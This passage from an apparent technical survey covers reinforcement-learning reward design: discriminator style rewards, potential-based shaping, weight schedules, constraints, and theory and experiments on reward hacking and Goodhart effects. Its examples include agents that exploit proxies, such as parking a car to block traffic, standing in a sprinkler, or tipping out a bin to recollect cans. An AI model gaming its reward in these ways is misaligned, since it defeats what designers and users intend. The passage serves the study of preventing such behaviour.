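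The constant part of a discriminator reward can be made to fit the potential-based form. Adding a constant c at every step is equivalent to giving every state the potential −c / (1 − γ), which is −69.3 when c = 0.693 and γ = 0.99. The end state must have a potential of zero, so the reward at the last step must be 69.3 instead of 0.693. Most programs leave out this final reward, which causes survival bias. The absorbing state in Discriminator-Actor-Critic supplies it when D is 1/2 everywhere. This makes the constant part of the reward harmless but leaves the differences between steps, which carry the information about style.

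The whole signal is harmless if the expert was pursuing the task reward itself and the conditions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning hold. The learned function f then equals the task reward plus a difference of potentials, so adding f only increases the scale of the task reward. However, a designer who adds a discriminator for style usually has examples of people who were not pursuing the robot's task reward.

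### Converting an arbitrary signal into a potential

In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice into a potential during training. Their method learns a potential for each state–action pair so that the differences between successive potentials reproduce the advice. They claimed that the optimal policy would stay the same if all potentials started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) found an error in the proof. When the agent chooses an action, it has to correct for the current potentials, which are no longer zero.

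They demonstrated the error in a two-by-two grid where the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the shortest route. The corrected method did, but when given good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, which defeats the purpose of shaping. Positive advice keeps pushing the learned potentials further below zero, so the latest correction takes away more than the earlier advice added.

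Bahrpeyma describes several later conversions, which Forbes and colleagues developed for bonuses that reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. One of them, Generalized Reward Matching, gives the agent the bonus and subtracts it later. If the agent receives 0.693 on one step, the program can subtract 0.70 on the next, which is worth 0.693 after discounting. The task must have episodes that end, the program must subtract the full bonus by then, and no adjustment can depend on the agent's future actions. Another conversion, ADOPS, uses the agent's estimates of future reward to adjust the bonus so that actions that are worse for the task remain worse overall. It doesn't need a fixed end to the episode, but it assumes that training eventually settles on stable policies. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare, ADOPS kept the benefit of the bonus where earlier conversions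 lost it. If applied to a discriminator reward, either conversion could help an agent find good behaviour, but neither would give it a lasting reason to keep the style.

A designer could instead use the discriminator's score as the potential, which then changes during training if the discriminator is co-trained. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if F uses the value of Φ(s) from when the agent left s and the value of Φ(s′) from when it arrived at s′. Bahrpeyma warns that when a potential depends on the agent's current policy, as a co-trained discriminator does, the proof applies to a larger problem whose state includes the learner, and so does not guarantee that the optimal policies of the original task stay the same. In algorithms that reuse stored experience, the terms also stop cancelling if the program updates Φ(s′) in an old record but not Φ(s).

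A potential that leaves the best behaviour unchanged may still not help the agent learn. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that a potential's usefulness depends on the task's own rewards and on the agent's initial estimates of future reward. In theory, adding a constant to every potential should make no difference, but it measurably changed how well shaping worked in the paper's experiments with neural networks.

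### How much weight is too much

Most designers who use a discriminator for style add its reward to the task reward with a fixed weight. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, trains a walking robot on a weighted sum of a discriminator reward and a task reward for moving at the commanded speed. The best behaviour depends on the weight, as a small example shows.

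Suppose an agent can reach a goal on its second step, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or go round a loop for any number of steps. The discount is 0.99, and the total reward is the task reward plus w times −log(1 − D). At first the discriminator cannot distinguish the loop from the route to the goal, so D is 1/2 and the discriminator term adds 0.693w at every step.

- goal: 0.99 × 10 + w × 0.693 × (1 + 0.99) ≈ 9.9 + 1.38w
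- loop: w × 0.693 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 69.3w

The loop has the higher return when w exceeds 9.9 / 67.9, or about 0.146. Below that weight, the added reward doesn't change the best policy, even though it isn't potential-based. Above it, the best policy never reaches the goal, so its task return drops from 9.9 straight to 0.

Suppose the discriminator trains on the agent's looping and learns to score it at D = 0.1, while the route to the goal still scores 1/2. Each step of the loop then earns 0.105w, looping forever earns 10.5w, and the threshold rises to about 1.08. The table gives the threshold for other scores.

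| D on the loop | Discriminator return of the loop | Weight above which looping wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 230.3 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 69.3 | 0.146 |
| 0.3 | 35.7 | 0.289 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 5.1 | 2.64 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | none |

With a fixed weight of 0.5, the loop is worth 34.7 and the goal 10.6 while D is 1/2. Once D on the loop has fallen to 0.1, the loop is worth only 5.3 and the goal is still worth 10.6, so the best policy changes from looping to reaching the goal. This improvement may not last. When the agent stops looping, new batches of its behaviour contain no loops, and if the examples contain none either, the discriminator no longer receives data that keeps its score for looping low. The trade-off between the two rewards can therefore shift while the discriminator is changing, even though the weight is fixed.

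*Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* caps the discriminator reward, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If every step on both routes earned a maximum reward of 1, looping would still earn more than reaching the goal at any weight above 0.101. Adding an absorbing state that also scores 1/2 works better here, because reaching the goal then earns 9.9 + 69.3w and looping earns 69.3w, so the goal is better at every weight. But if the discriminator comes to score the loop above the absorbing state, a large enough weight would make looping best again.

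### Annealing the weight to zero

Designers can also change the weight during training. The simplest schedule, called annealing, lowers it steadily to zero, so that only the task reward remains. In the example, if w falls linearly from 1 to 0 and D stays at 1/2, looping is the best policy for the first 85% of the schedule, and going to the goal is best after that. But an agent that has spent most of its training in the loop may seldom try the move to the goal, so finding the best policy depends on how much it still explores.

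Behboudian and colleagues reduce this risk with policy invariant explicit shaping, which estimates future task reward and future advice separately. The agent combines the two estimates only when it chooses an action, and the weight on the advice falls to zero. The estimates of task reward can therefore converge under the usual conditions, whatever the advice. In the two-by-two grid, the agent found the shortest route even with bad advice, and it learned faster with good advice. The best schedule for reducing the weight lasted 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so choosing a schedule well requires some idea of the advice's quality.

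Annealing the added reward's weight to zero keeps the best policy for the task reward optimal, but the added reward then has no lasting influence on style. For example, if an agent can do the task slightly faster by crawling, nothing in the reward favours walking once the weight is zero.

### Learning the weight

In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) present a method that learns the weight on the shaping reward by solving two nested optimisation problems. The lower level finds a policy that maximises the task reward plus the weighted shaping reward. The upper level adjusts the weight so that this policy earns as much task reward as possible. The weight can differ between states and actions and can be negative.

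Solving both levels exactly would give a result at least as good on the task reward as leaving the shaping reward out, since the weight can be set to zero. In practice, the program can't solve them exactly. The upper level needs an estimate of how the trained policy would respond to a small change in the weight, and Hu and colleagues offer three approximations of this. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires the lower level to have either a single best policy or best policies that are all equally good for the upper level. The looping example violates this condition at the threshold, where the two routes have the same total return but earn task returns of 9.9 and 0. On either side of the threshold, small changes in the weight don't change the best policy's task return, so they don't show which way to adjust the weight.

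Hu and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps. They deliberately penalised the agent whenever it made the pole more upright. An agent that received the penalty at full weight did badly throughout training. The learned weights turned negative, and when the agent could vary its force continuously, two of the three versions of the method balanced the pole for about 180 steps, close to the result of an agent without the penalty. A single learned weight worked better than weights that varied by state when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. The varying weights did better when the reward was helpful with the pole leaning one way and harmful with it leaning the other. All these shaping rewards were fixed formulas, whereas a co-trained discriminator would change what each weight means while the upper level was still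 estimating that weight's effect.

### Constraining one reward while maximising the other

A designer can limit how much task reward the agent may give up, instead of choosing a weight for the added reward. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) allows no loss at all. Its method maximises the sum of the task reward and a novelty bonus, while requiring the policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task reward alone. Since that best value isn't known in advance, the method trains a second policy on the task reward only, as a comparison. A multiplier on the task reward rises when the combined policy earns less task reward than the second policy, and falls when it earns more.

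In one test by Chen and colleagues, a location at the top of a map gave a reward of 1 per step, while dots that moved in each episode kept the bottom corridor looking new. Agents with a fixed weight on novelty tended to stay with the dots. The constrained agents did better than these and slightly better than agents with no bonus. Across 61 Atari games, the constrained method had an estimated 65% chance of outscoring training on the task reward alone, compared with 49% for a fixed weight. It had an estimated 59% chance of outscoring an annealed weight. The gains were less consistent with a different novelty bonus, and the study did not use a discriminator trained on examples.

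Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, use a constraint to train robots that walk in the style of recorded motions. They first train the robot on the task reward alone, then maximise the style reward while requiring the task return to stay above a chosen fraction of the best value so far. In one experiment, a humanoid robot had to cross stairs and stepping stones, but the recordings came from flat ground. When the style reward made up half of the total weight, the robot imitated the recordings well but failed at the task. With the constraint, it earned about as much task reward as a robot trained without the style reward, and imitated the recordings better than that robot did.

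The floor is set in units of task reward, so it doesn't change when the discriminator does. In the looping example, looping forever earns no task reward, so a floor of 90% rules it out whatever the value of D. The floor still permits some delay, because an agent that loops for ten steps and then goes to the goal receives a task return of 8.95, just above the floor of 8.91.

The guarantee holds only if the program satisfies the constraint. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) describes a known problem with such multipliers, which can swing up and down and make training unstable. Wen and colleagues limit the multiplier's influence to keep training stable, which makes their method somewhat less exact. A constraint can also be impossible to meet. For such cases, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented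 Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, propose steering the policy towards the closest problem that has a solution, and illustrate this with a toy driving task. Wen and colleagues avoid impossible floors by setting them only at task returns the robot has already achieved. If training on the task reward went badly, however, the floor is too low to protect much.

### When the best behaviour should change

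All these guarantees protect performance on the task reward, which may not be the true objective. A designer may add a discriminator because the task reward omits something, as Peng and colleagues did for natural movement. Wen and colleagues note that robots trained only for goals such as speed or stability can move in unnatural jerks, which makes them less robust. On a real four-legged robot, their method cut mechanical energy use by 14.5%. An added reward that left the best policy unchanged would not have achieved what these designers wanted. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* states the general principle that a designer should choose the agent's reward for the results it produces, judged by the designer's own reward, even if the two rewards differ.

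The same applies when the task reward has a loophole. If the can-collecting robot earns the most reward by tipping out its bin and refilling it, that remains the best policy under potential-based shaping, and annealing returns the agent to it. A learned weight could make things worse, because if the discriminator gives tipping a low score, the upper level can raise the can count by shrinking the weight or making it negative.

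With a constraint on task return, the outcome depends on how much the loophole earns. Suppose honest collecting earns 95 and tipping earns 100. A floor at 90% of the best return is then 90, so the discriminator reward can steer the robot towards honest collecting. If tipping earns 200, the floor is 180 and rules honest collecting out. In Wen and colleagues' version, the floor rises whenever the robot achieves a higher task return, so honest collecting stops meeting the constraint once the robot discovers a loophole this large during training. A designer who trusts the examples more than the task reward can instead maximise the task reward subject to a minimum discriminator score. However, that minimum is in units of D, so its meaning changes every time the discriminator is retrained.

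## Theory: how far a proxy can be optimised before the true objective falls

A floor on task return protects something that a program can compute, but usually no program can compute the true objective. A designer who trains an agent on a proxy therefore needs another reason to expect that more proxy reward will bring better behaviour. The theory assumes that the true objective can be written as a reward function, called the true reward here, even if nobody knows that function. Theorists have looked for a reason to trust the proxy in how it ranks policies, its angle to the true reward, its correlation with the true reward on familiar behaviour, and the size of its rarest errors.

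### Why almost every proxy can mislead

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. This holds if they rank all policies identically or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other unhackable pairs exist when the agent can use any stochastic policy, that is, choose its actions at random with any probabilities.

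Suppose a robot passes through an attic and a kitchen, and in each room it has two actions: clean or skip. The designer values both rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic. If the robot's choice in each room is fixed, the proxy is safe:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean neither | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen only | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean both | 1 | 2 |

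No policy in the table beats another on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward, but a randomised policy can. If the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.9 and never cleans the kitchen, its proxy and true returns are both 0.9. The proxy ranks this above cleaning only the kitchen, which has a proxy return of 0 but a true return of 1.

Let p and q be the probabilities of cleaning the attic and the kitchen. The proxy return is p and the true return is p + q. If the robot's policy has some randomness in both rooms, the robot can raise p slightly and lower q by more, which increases the proxy return and reduces the true one. Such a change exists whenever the two returns increase in different directions. The general proof uses occupancy measures in place of p and q, because expected return is always a sum of occupancies weighted by rewards.

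The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. In the example, always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time lowers the proxy return to 0.9 but raises the true return to 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement: the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line. They do if the robot has only one room and two actions, and then any non-trivial proxy either ranks all policies correctly or reverses the whole order. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that train in an imperfect simulator.

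The theorem shows only that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders. Training may never reach either policy, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict.

Reinforcement learning agents usually have stochastic policies, so the theorem applies to a discriminator reward throughout training. The reward is trivial if D is 1/2 everywhere and all episodes have the same length, but then the agent can learn nothing from it. A non-trivial reward must rank all policies exactly as the true objective does. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning achieves this only under the strong conditions described earlier.

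### The angle between two rewards

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why this can happen after a period in which the measure works well. The occupancy measures available to an agent form a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward function defines the direction in that space in which its return rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of the rewards that no policy can affect, then use the angle between the proxy and true reward directions to measure how much the two rewards disagree. At 0°, both rewards rank all policies identically.

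In a two-dimensional example, people in the recordings pick up 90% of the cans they see and stop to chat with 70% of the colleagues they pass. The robot starts at 50% for both. Let x be how often it picks up a can and y how often it stops beside someone. A proxy that points from the robot's behaviour towards the people's has a return of x + 0.5y. The designer wants the cans but not the stops, so the true return is x − 0.5y. The angle between the proxy and true reward directions is 53°.

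| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Every can picked up | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At first the robot follows the proxy's direction, and the true return rises because the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90°. Once it picks up every can, x can't increase, and the robot can gain more proxy reward only by stopping more often, which lowers the true return. In general, the path changes direction whenever it reaches a new face of the polytope, and after each change the true return can start to fall.

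Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most θ. The slope between two policies is the gain in proxy return divided by the distance between their occupancy measures. Training should stop when this slope falls below sin θ times the proxy's steepest slope. In the example, the steepest slope is 1.12 and the slope along the last stretch is 0.5. With θ = 53° the threshold is 0.89, so training stops before the last stretch, when the true return is at its peak.

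Above the threshold, no true reward within the angle θ can have fallen. Below it, at least one must have, though not necessarily the one the designer has in mind. For example, if the true return were 0.5x + y, which is only 37° from the proxy, continuing would have raised it from 1.25 to 1.5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often the true return falls in real projects.

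A designer using a discriminator has no obvious way to find the angle θ. High accuracy is not evidence that the angle is small, since a discriminator could separate people from the robot very accurately by how often they stop. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive evaluation, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the rule may do no better than ordinary training.

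### Correlation under a base policy

The angle does not depend on which behaviour is familiar. Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have seen, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan build this into their theory in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained to maximise average speed breaks this correlation by parking a car on a motorway slip road, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind the parked car wait indefinitely.

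Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true reward. It measures every gain relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. If a policy gains G in proxy reward, its gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) · (G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It is the sum, over all state–action pairs, of the squared difference between the two policies' frequencies divided by the base policy's frequency.

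The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy, where r is the correlation between the two. The remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the remainder's average by more than its standard deviation times √χ², where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

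With r = 0.8 and G = 1, a policy with χ² = 1.5 gains at least 0.33 in true reward. This lower bound falls to zero at χ² = 2.78. At χ² = 4 it is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Their bound is

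r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

The newer bound guarantees a larger gain, 0.38 instead of 0.33 at χ² = 1.5. But both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so the newer one does not certify any more policies as safe.

Neither bound covers a policy that does something the base policy never does, whether that is an exploit or a new and better behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in some environments, no policy can raise their bound above zero even though a better policy exists, so optimising the bound prevents hacking but brings no improvement.

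The theorem also needs a positive correlation. A reward model fitted to ratings of the base policy's behaviour can meet this condition, because r is at least 0.9 if the model's mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance. No similar bound links a discriminator's score to the true reward. In the earlier example where people drop cans more often than the robot does, D was 0.67 for dropping a can and 0.44 for putting one in the bin. Such a discriminator's score can correlate negatively with what the designer wants.

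### Why the usual penalty is not enough

When companies train language models on human preferences, they usually add a KL penalty, which compares the trained policy's action probabilities with those of a reference policy. The penalty derived from the theorem in *Correlated Proxies* differs from this one in two ways.

It compares occupancies because small changes in action probabilities can add up over many steps. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of leaving a safe corridor at each step and can't return. With a discount of 0.99, it spends about 50% of its discounted time in the corridor. If the chance rises to 2%, that share drops to 34%, although the robot's action probabilities have hardly changed. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that no penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

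It uses χ² because KL divergence grows slowly when the trained policy starts taking actions that are very rare under the base policy. Suppose the trained policy takes a certain action 10% of the time. If the base policy takes it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.14 and χ² is 0.82. If the base policy takes it 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37 and χ² is 9.8.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five tasks where unrestricted training leads to reward hacking. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commute times. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy gives more weight to saving money than to health. In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one stands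 in for the true reward. In the tomato task, a robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants appear watered from there. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | χ² on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
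| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty did best in every row, by a wide margin for glucose and a narrow one for the chatbot. The chatbot gives one response to each prompt, so penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancies, and only the choice between KL and χ² matters. In the pandemic task, every method did far worse than an agent trained on the true reward.

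The best weight can be hard to find without access to the true reward. In the traffic task, cutting the χ² weight from 0.00004 to 0.00001 lowered the median from about −1,150 to −54,350. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best weights, and Liu and colleagues point out that a designer could not do this in practice.

### A discriminator that measures distance

In a large environment, nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. If D is the probability that a sample comes from the base policy, then (1 − D) / D estimates how much more often the agent does something than the base policy does. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation or ORPO, alternates between updating the discriminator and training the agent on

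proxy reward − (λ / √χ²) · (1 − D) / D,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the program estimates χ² from the same discriminator. The version with a KL penalty on occupancies instead uses

proxy reward + λ · (log D − log(1 − D)).

This is a task reward plus a weighted discriminator reward, with the base policy's behaviour as the examples. A designer who adds this reward to encourage a style is therefore also limiting how far the agent can move away from the examples, which can protect against errors in the task reward. The protection depends on the formula, as the values for increasingly unfamiliar behaviour show:

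| D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) | −(1 − D) / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 | −9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.60 | −99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 | −999 |

With −log(1 − D), the agent loses at most 0.69 by moving from behaviour that matches the examples to behaviour entirely unlike them. A large error in the task reward could easily outweigh this loss. The χ² term has no such limit in theory, but Laidlaw and colleagues clip it to keep training stable. They also discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². In the glucose task, they could compare the discriminator with the exact occupancies, and the estimate was good.

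The estimated ratio may be less accurate elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO agents still visited states that the reference policy never reached, where the penalty should have been enormous. They traced this to the discriminator, which received only a few updates in each round of training, and found that more updates greatly reduced these visits. They also proved a bound on the ratio's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. But the bound averages the error over the reference policy's behaviour, so it does not limit the error in states that the reference policy never visits, where an agent is most likely to find an exploit.

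### When rare errors are very large

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how a KL penalty can fail even when it stays close to zero. They model the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that with heavy-tailed error, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true value is light-tailed, its average barely moves from the reference policy's when the divergence is small, so almost all of the extra proxy reward is error.

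A policy can add 10 to its average reward if a fraction 10/t of its outputs have an error above t. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when the reference policy's probability of such an error is 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| t | Share of outputs | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

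When the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain with a smaller penalty by producing outputs with rarer, more extreme errors. This advantage disappears when the tail is light, because the rarity of those errors adds as much to the penalty as their size removes.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, however. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors occur only for outputs of middling quality. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs, so selecting for high scores never produces excellent ones. They suspect that such dependence explains why true performance falls in measured over-optimisation curves, even though the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails.

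They tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or generated texts. Two of the three sets of rewards looked light-tailed, and the third, from the larger model on random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward text 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

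How large a discriminator's reward can get depends on the formula that computes it from the output D. D lies between 0 and 1 and log D is never above 0, so neither can produce a large positive reward. The reward −log(1 − D) has no upper limit, but an optimal discriminator still gives it a light tail. The density ratio x averages at most 1 over the behaviour the discriminator trained against, so x exceeds any value k at most 1/k of the time. A reward above 10 requires x to exceed about 22,000, so it can occur in at most one step in 22,000. A real network can break this limit by wrongly outputting a D very close to 1.

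A bounded reward can still be hacked. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit with D = 1 once in a million outputs, and all its other outputs have D = 0.5. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(D/β) and then rescales. With β = 0.1, the exploit makes up 0.015% of outputs. With β = 0.05 it makes up 2.2%, and with β = 0.03 it makes up 95%.

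### Proxies that change during training

Most of these theorems compare policies under one fixed proxy, but a co-trained discriminator produces a new proxy at each update. Karwowski and colleagues' test applies to any two policies and any proxy, so a designer could apply it to each update, but would need a valid θ for every version of the discriminator. Finding one becomes harder as the agent's behaviour approaches the examples, because the reward flattens and estimation errors increasingly determine the reward's direction. The guarantee that the rule picks the best stopping point also fails, because it assumes that one proxy's slope decreases steadily along the path.

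The correlation bound likewise holds for each version of the discriminator, but the correlation r may differ between versions, and gains measured under different versions cannot be added together. In ORPO, by contrast, the proxy stays fixed and the discriminator only measures distance. The discriminator must be retrained because that distance changes whenever the agent does. Liu and colleagues go further and recalculate the worst-case reward for each new policy. They can prove that training converges because every candidate reward must have the same correlation with one fixed proxy.

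Other recent work studies proxies that improve with human feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward written by a person and learn a correction to it. In each round, they train an agent on the current reward, and people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The correction mainly lowers the reward where the original proxy was too high. For small environments where the true return is a weighted sum of known features, Hatgis-Kessell et al. prove that a version of the method with extra exploration has sublinear regret, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero over time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) extends a theory of learned simulators to reward models that designers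 retrain on new human preferences, treating reward hacking as equivalent to a gap between simulator and reality.

Both approaches rely on fresh human judgements about which behaviour is better. Retraining a discriminator adds only more samples of the agent's behaviour, so it does not meet the assumptions behind these results. Retraining does support a different guarantee, because returns depend only on occupancies. An agent that matches the examples' occupancies exactly earns the same true return as the people who recorded them, whatever the true reward is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above, if χ² relative to the examples is 0.01, the agent's true return is within 0.1 standard deviations of theirs.

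In the example with the cans and the chatting colleagues, the people's true return is 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55. A robot that fully optimises the frozen proxy earns 0.5. If retraining makes the robot match the people, it earns 0.55. The best policy, which picks up every can and never stops, would earn 1, but a discriminator that keeps learning would penalise the robot for stopping less often than people do.

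## Experiments on what the discriminator learns to recognise

The cases so far assume that the designer knows which features the discriminator uses. When the discriminator is a neural network that receives camera images, nobody chooses those features, so researchers have to find them by experiment. Tests on simulated robot arms show that a discriminator can separate examples from agent behaviour almost perfectly while giving the agent a nearly useless reward.

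### How an improving agent can spoil its own reward

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why this problem can grow during training. At first the agent fails, so the discriminator can tell its camera frames from the expert's by features that matter to the task, such as whether a block is in the air. As the agent improves, those features separate the two sets of frames less well. The discriminator is still trained to separate them, so its output comes to depend more on spurious features.

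Suppose the block is in the air in 60% of the example frames and 2% of an untrained agent's frames. If the discriminator uses only this feature, the optimal D is 0.97 when the block is in the air and 0.29 when it isn't. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 3.43 for a lifted block and 0.34 otherwise. Once the agent also keeps the block up in 60% of its frames, the optimal D is 1/2 in both cases. Now suppose the discriminator has memorised where a second, irrelevant block stood in every example. It can then give nearly every agent frame a D close to 0, so the agent gets almost no reward whether or not it lifts the first block.

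Image generators are less exposed to this problem because they control every pixel the discriminator receives, whereas a robot can't change the room's brightness or the objects' starting positions.

One partial remedy is to keep successful behaviour rare in the agent's data. Żołna and colleagues do this with actor early stopping, which restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. If this cut the share of agent frames with the block in the air from 60% to 5%, the optimal D for such a frame would be 0.92 instead of 0.5, and lifting would still earn a clear reward.

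### Tests with a darker gripper and extra blocks

For each task, Żołna and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from people who steered a simulated arm with a hand-held controller. They compared GAIL, GAIL with early stopping, and their own method, TRAIL, which combines early stopping with a constraint on the discriminator. They scored the agents by the number of steps, out of 200, on which the task was complete.

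TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on all of the first four tasks, which were lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. GAIL did poorly overall, and GAIL with early stopping failed completely at insertion, even though nobody had deliberately added a spurious feature.

The next test added a visual difference by making the gripper a different shade in the demonstrations than in the agent's environment, as might happen when a real robot wears or gets scratched. GAIL with early stopping became worse at lifting, while TRAIL lifted the block more reliably than the demonstrators had.

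In another test, the gripper looked the same in both settings, but two extra blocks lay on the table. The results table gives the approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs. Data augmentation here means randomly changing the brightness, cropping, rotation and similar properties of the discriminator's images.

| Method | Lift | Lift, no augmentation | Lift with extra blocks | Extra blocks, no augmentation |
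|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 | 30 | 5 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 165 | 180 | 10 |

GAIL and TRAIL did about equally well at ordinary lifting, but adding extra blocks cut GAIL's score from 165 to 30. Żołna and colleagues attribute this to GAIL's discriminator memorising the initial block positions in all 100 training demonstrations. They tested this explanation on 25 demonstrations held out of training. GAIL's discriminator scored the training demonstrations near 1 but the held-out ones below 0.5, so it classified successful human behaviour as the agent's. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets about the same.

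Żołna and colleagues also started the agent's training episodes from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the agent from the demonstrator. GAIL with early stopping then did much better. This is strong evidence that the spurious feature caused the earlier failure, because the change removed that feature and left the task the same. The experiments do not show how often discriminators fail this way in practice, because the researchers chose the extra blocks and the gripper's shade to provoke the failure and ran all the tests in simulation.

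In another test, Żołna and colleagues gave the agent a reward that contained no information about the task, replacing the discriminator with a rule that gave 1 to every example frame and 0 to every agent frame. The agent still reached about half of TRAIL's score at ordinary lifting, because its learning algorithm also trained on the stored demonstrations. With the extra blocks, it scored below 5. A moderate score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything useful.

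### Constraining sets and the limits of regularisation

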